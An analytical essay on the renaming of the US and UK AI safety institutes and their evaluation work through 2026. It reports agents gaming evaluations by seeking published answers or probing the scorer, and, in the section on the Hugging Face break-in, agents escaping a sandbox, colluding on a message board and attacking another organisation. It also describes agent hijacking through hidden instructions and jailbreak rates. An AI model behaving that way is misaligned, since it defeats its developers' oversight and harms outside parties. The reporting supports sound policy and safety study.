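Kyle's promise held best for the institute's existing work. The institute kept testing models for hacking, chemical and biological dangers, weak safeguards and loss of control, and it still worked with the companies on a voluntary basis. But the programme also changed. Crime became a new area, and alignment and control grew from a small part of the institute's work into two of its main subjects. The new name explains the work on crime. The growth of alignment and control probably owes more to the models,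 which by 2026 were doing things that the institute could only imagine in 2023.

The exception is discrimination, which the institute had studied little and then dropped. Its research on persuasion and emotional dependence shows that it could still study harms to ordinary people when it could connect those harms to security or resilience. It could probably have justified studying biased decisions in banks or hospitals in the same way, but Kyle had told it not to study them.

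## What the US center worked on after the change of name

The US center kept testing AI models under its new name, but most of the evaluations it published were of Chinese systems. Two of the six tasks Lutnick gave it in June 2025 concerned foreign AI, and the center published a report on them within four months.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

That report came out on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment comparing DeepSeek with the leading American models. The center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI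 Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The table shows some of the capability scores, as percentages of tasks solved. CAISI republished them that December for comparison with a newer Chinese model.

| Benchmark | Subject | Best American model | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 |
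| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 77.6 |

DeepSeek was almost level on general knowledge and furthest behind on hacking. In 2024 both institutes had treated a high score on a hacking test as a warning. In this evaluation the center treated a high score as good performance and DeepSeek's low score as a shortcoming, although a model that is bad at hacking is also less useful to criminals. The tests were similar to earlier ones, but the center was now using them partly to measure which models were ahead.

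The center also found that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35 per cent less on average. This was surprising because DeepSeek had become famous for its low prices.

The security tests showed the widest gaps between DeepSeek's models and the American ones. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the leading American models. In the center's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The center also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. With one common technique, R1-0528 answered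 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The hijacking result is more useful than the jailbreaking result. A business that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email is taking a real risk and may not know it. The jailbreaking gap matters less because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals altogether, as the center acknowledged in a later report.

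In the last test, the center's staff asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. They measured how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these as the American models did, but the rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated 5 per cent of the party's talking points in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

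This test could detect only one kind of slant, so a model that repeated Russian or American talking points would have got a perfect score. The test was adequate for a center ordered to look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries, but it does not show that the American models were politically neutral.

Lutnick's claim that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" went beyond the evidence. The center had tested models from only one Chinese company, and three of its six main findings, on performance, cost and the rapid spread of Chinese models, did not show that the models were dangerous. The report was still politically useful. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant, compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on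 steroids".

Some developers were angry. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare, and pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data. The lack of evidence for backdoors is notable because Lutnick had specifically asked the center to look for them. It doesn't undermine the hijacking result, though, because an agent that obeys a stranger's email is insecure even if its developer meant no harm.

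### Later evaluations of Chinese models

In November 2025 the center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found the model the most capable from China at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These scores are not comparable with September's because the center had expanded its set of political questions. The center also counted downloads, as part of the market research that Lutnick's third task called for. A month after its release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

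The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, measured the gap between the two countries more carefully. The staff borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The staff fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and expressed ability on a scale like chess ratings, where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

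CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of the nine it ran on V4 used tasks that were not public. CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the September finding on cost. It published nothing this time about hijacking, jailbreaks or CCP narratives.

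CAISI examined security again that summer when it tested GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open model at its release in June, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but the center's automated attacks got through more easily than they did against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component and stated no bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

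The GLM-5.2 report reads much like the old institute's work. The center examined what the model could do, who could misuse it and how well its safeguards worked, and it credited the Chinese developer where the results were good. The report again had no section on political narratives.

### American models, Britain and chemistry

The center's testing of American models is harder to follow because it happens under voluntary agreements and often before release. By July 2026 the center was responsible for testing unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

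An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report suggests that this cooperation was fairly close. For comparison, the center ran GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, to test the models' full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the center could hardly have done this without the companies' help.

The center also made agreements with organizations that do not build frontier models. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI that federal agencies are considering buying.

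The partnership with Britain continued after both institutes were renamed. In July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. The choice of a Chinese model suited the instructions that Kyle and Lutnick had given. In October the British institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the US center as one of the institute's partners in three years of testing and research.

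The center's main published work on chemical weapons risk came through Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers. On 28 October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, as real ones tend to be, because a procedure for making a useful substance may also work for a dangerous one.

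Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. Typical models answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. More worryingly, models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

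A correct answer to a chemistry question is still a long way from a weapon, so DualChem gives only indirect evidence of danger. A better measure is uplift, the extra help that a person gets from AI beyond what they could manage without it. To measure it, researchers can give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how they do. The center issued draft guidance on such studies in November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

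### Cheating models and rogue agents

The first task Lutnick set, writing voluntary guidelines, led to several technical documents. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is about how to make tests of language models valid and reproducible. Another publication covered the statistics of these tests.

The center also studied how AI agents cheat on tests, and its research blog has a post on the problem called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it. For example, an agent asked to break into a practice server might search the internet for a published solution. A tester who missed this would overrate the agent's hacking skill. The behaviour is also a small case of misalignment, because the agent has pursued the score instead of what the tester wanted.

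In October 2026 the center, the national cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go wrong during training and testing. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says the practices are for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes steps for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents.

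This is guidance on loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of his list sixteen months earlier. By the time it appeared, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so the risk had become "demonstrable" by any reading of his phrase. NIST's cybersecurity staff took a similarly broad view. Their November report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as from attacks and misuse.

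### What would have counted as safety in 2024

Most of this work would have fitted under the old name. Elizabeth Kelly's plans for 2024 gave priority to testing frontier models for national-security risks, which covers the hacking and biology tests and the work with Britain. DualChem has the clearest link to the old institute, since Scale and the center announced their partnership in February 2025, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the idea came from the company's dealings with the old institute and that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The guidance on rogue agents would also have fitted, since Biden's order had covered escape from human control.

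The exceptions are the price comparisons, the download counts and the test for CCP narratives. Nobody in 2024 would have called a Chinese model's popularity a safety problem. The test for CCP narratives is harder to classify. NIST treated misinformation as a risk of generative AI at the time, and a chatbot that gives false answers about Chinese history spreads misinformation. But the center would have had little reason to look for falsehoods from only one government.

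The center seems to have published little or nothing of its own on Lutnick's last task, defending American companies against foreign regulation. This is unsurprising, since the task is mostly diplomacy.

### Money, directors and silence

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

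The center also had trouble keeping a director. The Hill reported, according to PYMNTS, that the White House pushed out Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, although one report said the post was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting director while still running the agency, and the center had no permanent head in November.

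There were other signs that the center had lost standing. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, did not name the center among the agencies involved, even though hacking was one of the center's strongest subjects.

In the summer of 2026 the center also stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained that the center had no director and criticized its "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation". Lutnick had shown off the center's test of Chinese narratives the previous autumn, and now a Democrat wanted the results released, so this political part of the center's work had supporters in both parties.

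The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had stopped publishing evaluations, but not its other work. Its guidance on rogue agents had appeared three weeks earlier, and its draft on uplift followed two weeks later. Guidance helps people choosing a model to run their own tests, but they also want to know which models failed. The reason for the halt is still unclear. The center may have lacked a director willing to approve the reports, or officials may have wanted to keep the results private.

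### The Obernolte bill

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who had proposed renaming the institute in early 2025. The bill, which has backers in both parties, would establish the center by statute and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the center's current funding. It would also change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

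Obernolte himself called the sum insufficient. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but feared that a large figure would delay the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

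The full House had apparently not voted on the bill by early December 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Protection or neglect

One explanation of this record is that the new name protected the center. Republicans who distrusted "AI safety" could support a body that promised standards, innovation and tests of Chinese models. Lutnick had attacked the old institute's work as censorship, but within four months he was boasting about the center's work. A unanimous committee vote would probably have been harder to get for a body called the AI Safety Institute.

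The center survived the dismissals of early 2025, the greatest danger it faced, before it was renamed. The new name did not help Burns, whose problem was his connection with Anthropic.

The other explanation is that the administration dropped "safety" from the name because it did not care much about the work, and then neglected the center. The lack of money, leadership and publications fits this, but the timing fits less well. The center was productive for about a year after the renaming, and its worst troubles began in April 2026. Its shortage of money also predated the renaming. Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name too, but ministers kept funding it.

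The new name probably helped the center keep its supporters in Congress, and it made the center's tests of Chinese models easy for Republicans to praise. Unlike the British institute, however, the center still had neither several years of promised funding nor a government that wanted to hear the results.

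## Two later renamings: the international network and the US center again

The British and US governments each announced the new name and the revised remit together in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much the name alone mattered. Two later renamings make the effects of name and remit easier to separate. The international network of AI institutes dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025 and carried on with much the same work. The US center took a third name in autumn 2026, and its published tasks barely changed.

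### The international network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired it. They understood safety fairly broadly. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content. In their first joint test, members checked how well one of Meta's models handled general knowledge and different languages, and how often it made things up.

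In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute became its coordinator. The stated reason was essentially that the new name was more accurate, since the members mostly worked together on how to test advanced AI. Kyle had given a similar reason for renaming the British institute, but it is more convincing here because the network had never had the staff or the mandate to make anyone safe. In their joint tests during 2025, the members were trying to learn how to test models reliably, as well as how the models performed.

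The old name also no longer fit the membership. Britain and the United States no longer had safety institutes, France's body is named for evaluation and security, and the EU takes part through its AI Office. It would have been awkward for American officials to keep attending meetings of "AI Safety Institutes" after Lutnick had criticised the idea. That may have contributed to the change, although no public document shows that the US government asked for it.

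By spring 2026 the network had published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement, according to NIST. This work would also have fit the network's old name.

When the network dropped "safety" from its name, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes, and Australia had just announced one. India, which was not a founding member, had set one up earlier in 2025. Like the UK and US institutes, these bodies test models and study how to test them, but some also cover subjects that the UK and US dropped. Japan's guide to evaluating AI safety covers fairness and misinformation as well as security, and India's institute supports projects on reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. Keeping the name probably didn't cause the broader remit, but a government that wants its institute to study fairness has less reason to stop calling the work safety.

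### "Super intelligence"

The US center got its third name because Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a replacement, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The whole process took about a week, and the resulting executive order cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

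Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. He told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He also told them to stop acknowledging the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

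Trump argued in the order that the name no longer fit the technology, because today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence and do more than imitate human thinking. At a lunch with technology executives that day, he said, "It's superior intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Neither explanation concerned safety, security or the center.

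For now, the order defines "super intelligence" as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including a spam filter. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November.

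Supporters of the term "super intelligence" think it prepares people for what is coming. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI policy programme after the order. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond argues that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to language models, while "super intelligence" refers to persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. He may be right that such agents should have their own term, particularly now that AI is producing major mathematical discoveries. But his argument undermines the order, because Trump also applied the new term to simpler systems such as chess engines.

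Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, made nearly the same distinction when he rejected the change. He said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported both objections and found that federal departments were mostly complying, though several used both terms on the same page. Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

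Jason Blazakis raised a different worry in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), arguing that Trump had entered a dispute about where AI is leading. Optimists associate superintelligence with scientific breakthroughs and prosperity. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, associate it with human extinction because they think nobody could control it. Trump himself seems to have felt some of this tension, saying of the technology in early December, "Sometimes it might be too super."

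The most practical objection is that the new term could cause confusion. International standards, state laws and company policies still say "AI", and the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that federal terminology could drift away from them. Such a drift would matter more for NIST than for most agencies because a standards body's job is largely to produce precise shared vocabulary. An American delegation that wants to lead international work on AI standards will now have to explain that "SI" means the same thing as other countries' "AI", at least until Congress decides otherwise.

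### The third name and the six tasks

The new name took effect within two weeks of the order. NIST edited its general web page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, the day after Trump signed, and posted a notice that it was updating its communications. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. There seems to have been no separate announcement, so the exact date is unclear. The White House took longer to update AI.gov, which still used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and had become SI.gov by 29 October, as Inside the Suits recorded.

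The order explains why "AI" left the center's name but not the other changes. Replacing only "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also adds "Advancing" and puts innovation before standards. Putting innovation first could signal that the center is now meant to give it more weight, but it is at least as likely that the wording was chosen to produce the abbreviation CAISSI, which is almost the same as the old one.

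The center's task list is a better guide to whether its priorities changed. The table's June 2025 wording comes from Lutnick's statement. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* both reproduced parts of it, and NIST (2025) repeated its opening sentence in a summary that month. The later wording was on NIST's page for the center in late November 2026.

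| Part of the text | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Industry's main contact for testing and research on "commercial AI systems" | "AI" becomes "SI" |
| 1. Guidelines and standards | Help industry write voluntary standards with the Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of NIST | "AI" becomes "SI"; the partner becomes "NIST staff" |
| 2. Agreements and national-security tests | Focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | "AI" becomes "SI" |
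| 3. Comparisons with rivals | Assess American and adversary systems, foreign adoption and competition | "AI" becomes "SI" |
| 4. Foreign threats | Look for vulnerabilities, malign influence and backdoors in adversaries' systems | "AI" becomes "SI" |
| 5. Coordination | Work with defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and the White House science office | No change of substance |
| 6. Work abroad | Oppose burdensome foreign rules; seek dominance of AI standards with the Information Technology Laboratory | "AI" becomes "SI"; the partner becomes "NIST staff" |

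Besides the new term, the only change is that the text no longer mentions the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that produces its cybersecurity standards and its AI risk framework. The phrase "NIST staff" still includes the laboratory's employees, and NIST still listed the laboratory on its website after the order. The omission could matter if it meant the center would stop working with these employees, who know the most about writing standards. But the new wording may just give the center more freedom to choose whom it works with, and NIST may have made the edit months before the name changed.

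Whoever updated the page seems to have done little more than replace words. The fifth task still refers to the Department of Defense, even though Trump had by then told officials to call it the Department of War.

The remit therefore still omitted loss of control, discrimination and the testing of models before release. The omission of loss of control is now stranger, because the center is named after the kind of system that most worries people concerned about it. If "super intelligence" had its usual meaning, the center would surely have a task about keeping such systems under human control.

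If Obernolte's bill passed in its present form, the center would get a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the word "AI". A name set by Congress would override one chosen by the Commerce Department.

### Guidance that goes beyond the tasks

That autumn, the center issued its practices for handling rogue AI agents and its draft on measuring uplift. These two documents help test how much the center's written tasks limit its work.

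The guidance on rogue agents goes beyond the list by covering loss of control. Its full title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, shows that it also deals with an earlier stage than most of the remit. Lutnick described the center's purpose in terms of "commercial" systems, but a model in training is not yet a product and may never become one. The incidents of summer 2026 happened at this stage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was using them.

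The guidance could arguably still fall under the first task, which covers practices to improve the security of SI systems, but only by broadening "security" to include harm that no person intended. Kyle had broadened the word in the same way for the British institute, but he said so openly.

The draft on uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027, stays closer to the list. Its most obvious use is to find out whether a model makes it easier for someone to build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and Lutnick named all three subjects. It also makes the phrase "demonstrable risks" more useful. In a hypothetical test, if 10 of 100 volunteers completed a difficult laboratory task with only the internet, and 30 of another 100 completed it with a model as well, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. Officials would learn little from such a result about an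 agent acting without a user, because uplift measures what a person gains from the model.

So the center could work on loss of control without a new remit, once events had made the subject hard to ignore. That is reassuring about the staff, but a future director could drop the work without changing the published tasks.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This was the most important change to the center in autumn 2026, although it did not alter the center's name or tasks. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring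 the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in the story ABC News published, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It is unclear whether anyone physically moved, or whether the change affected all the center's staff or only its leaders.

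There are good arguments for the arrangement. The center had no permanent director, a small budget and little influence, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. It would also help if the people who test models could speak directly to those who decide how to respond to the results. Reuters says the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and a warning that takes weeks to pass through the Commerce Department could arrive after the model is public.

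Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, or soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the Associated Press she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Her concern is reasonable, because Trump had asked AI companies in September to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration had not said how it would check that they did. A bad result for one of those companies would embarrass the White House too.

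The critics have no example yet of an altered finding. The center has stopped publishing evaluations of particular models, but this is not good evidence of interference, because it stopped in the summer, before the move that The Information reported. White House involvement may have begun earlier, however. The Information reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months before, which would be around April. The center published its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 after that, so their involvement did not immediately stop publication.

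The arrangement is more worrying because outsiders can't check the center's results. The Associated Press compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public. If someone in the White House asked that agency to improve a car's score, researchers could compare the published score with the data. The center has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models and tests unreleased American ones in private, so outsiders probably wouldn't notice if a finding about an American model changed.

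Under its fifth task, the center was already supposed to work with Kratsios's office as one of several partners that would help it develop and run tests. Taking direction from that office is a different relationship, but NIST did not have to revise the task list to allow it.

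## What the renamings show about the meaning of "safety"

Peter Kyle called the new name of the British institute a better description of its work, and his critics called it a retreat. They disagreed partly about the facts, but they also meant different things by "safety". At least three groups use the word in different senses, and "security" has two senses of its own. Six hazards help to tell them apart:

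- a tool that a benefits office uses to find likely fraud, and that wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others
- a faked video of a candidate that spreads in the week before an election
- a chatbot that helps a novice towards making a dangerous pathogen
- the theft of a model's weights from its developer
- a medical chatbot that tells someone having a heart attack to take an antacid
- an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and into another organisation's computers

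### Who means what

The oldest technical meaning of "safety" comes from engineers who work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They define it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", wording from an international standard quoted in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The definition allows for some risk, since no aircraft is perfectly safe, and it applies to a whole system in a particular use. A medical chatbot could be safe for explaining what a drug does but unsafe for deciding who needs an ambulance.

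These engineers mainly count deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment as harms. The antacid case is clearly a safety failure in this sense. The benefits tool case is one only indirectly, if people who lose their income become ill. Khlaaf and Myers West also separate misuse from safety hazards, because misuse does not reveal a fault in how a system does its job. On this view, the novice's pathogen is a serious problem but not a safety hazard.

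*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces much of the AI safety field to a different worry in the mid-2000s, that a future AI more capable than people might pursue goals that harmed humanity. "Safety" meant preventing that. As AI spread, some researchers used the word for more dangers, and by 2025 the International AI Safety Report included malicious use. People in this tradition care most about the pathogen and the escaped agent, because a worse version of either could kill a great many people.

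Civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute use "safety" to include protection from discrimination and other social harms. Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director, told LBC that the British government risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The benefits tool, the faked video and the antacid all fall under this meaning. These groups accept that pathogens are dangerous but usually leave work on them to others.

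Lin and colleagues want to define security by intent, using "security" for resistance to deliberate attacks on an AI system and "safety" for unintended harm. They reason that accidents and attacks call for different tools, and give the example of Alice sending Bob a message. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob can recalculate to see whether anything changed. This doesn't stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

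This works well for the antacid, which would count as a safety failure, and for the stolen weights, which are a security failure. It works less well for the novice. If the novice tricks the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, that is an attack on the system. If the chatbot simply answers, the novice still intends harm but hasn't attacked the system, so the case falls between the two definitions.

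By "security", Kyle and Howard Lutnick mostly meant national security, which covers the novice because it concerns threats to the country, whether or not anyone attacks an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, the security company Irregular and others, acknowledges this wider use but mostly sets it aside, defining AI security as the area where AI and cybersecurity meet. The experts consulted for the study ranked a standard set of terms among the ten most cost-effective improvements the field could make.

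### Sorting the six hazards

In the table, "partly" means the answer depends on who caused the hazard or how. "No" means the hazard falls outside the usual scope of that meaning or remit, even if everyone would agree it is bad.

| Hazard | System safety engineering | Preventing catastrophe | Preventing social harm | Defence against attackers | National security | UK remit, 2025 | US remit, 2025 |
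|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefits tool | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Political deepfake | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Novice and pathogen | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Medical chatbot's error | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Escaped agent | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

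Several entries are debatable. The deepfake is rated "partly" under the British remit because Kyle promised to protect democratic values from people who would use AI against them. It is rated "partly" under the American remit because Lutnick asked the center to look for malign foreign influence from adversaries' systems. A faked video by a local prankster would probably fall outside both remits.

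None of the five meanings covers all six hazards. The British government's 2023 definition of safety covered all but the theft of model weights. But a definition that broad doesn't help set priorities, and an institute with a few dozen researchers still had to choose which hazards to work on.

The American remit covers the same hazards as national security. The British one differs from national security in two ways. Kyle included the escaped agent, and he did not list protecting companies' models among the institute's main concerns, although he said the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre. The US center has become more explicit about theft since 2025. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" as one of the center's five focus areas.

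The benefits tool and the medical chatbot fall outside both remits. Neither involves an enemy, and both hurt people one at a time, so they are hard to describe as threats to a nation. Courts and medical regulators can deal with some of this harm, but they usually see a system only once people are using it. The British institute had once listed the safety of AI advice, which is close to the medical case, among the societal impacts it studied.

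### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no direct access to the internet, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They found one another through a shared store of software, set up a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their joint attempts to cheat.

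*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) says that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator that read many of the agents' transcripts, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, at least a week after the attack began. Covino and colleagues call the attack the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions.

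Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "This safety is not that safety"), repeats a test from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for telling safety from security. Safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to it. By this test, the incident was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for Hugging Face.

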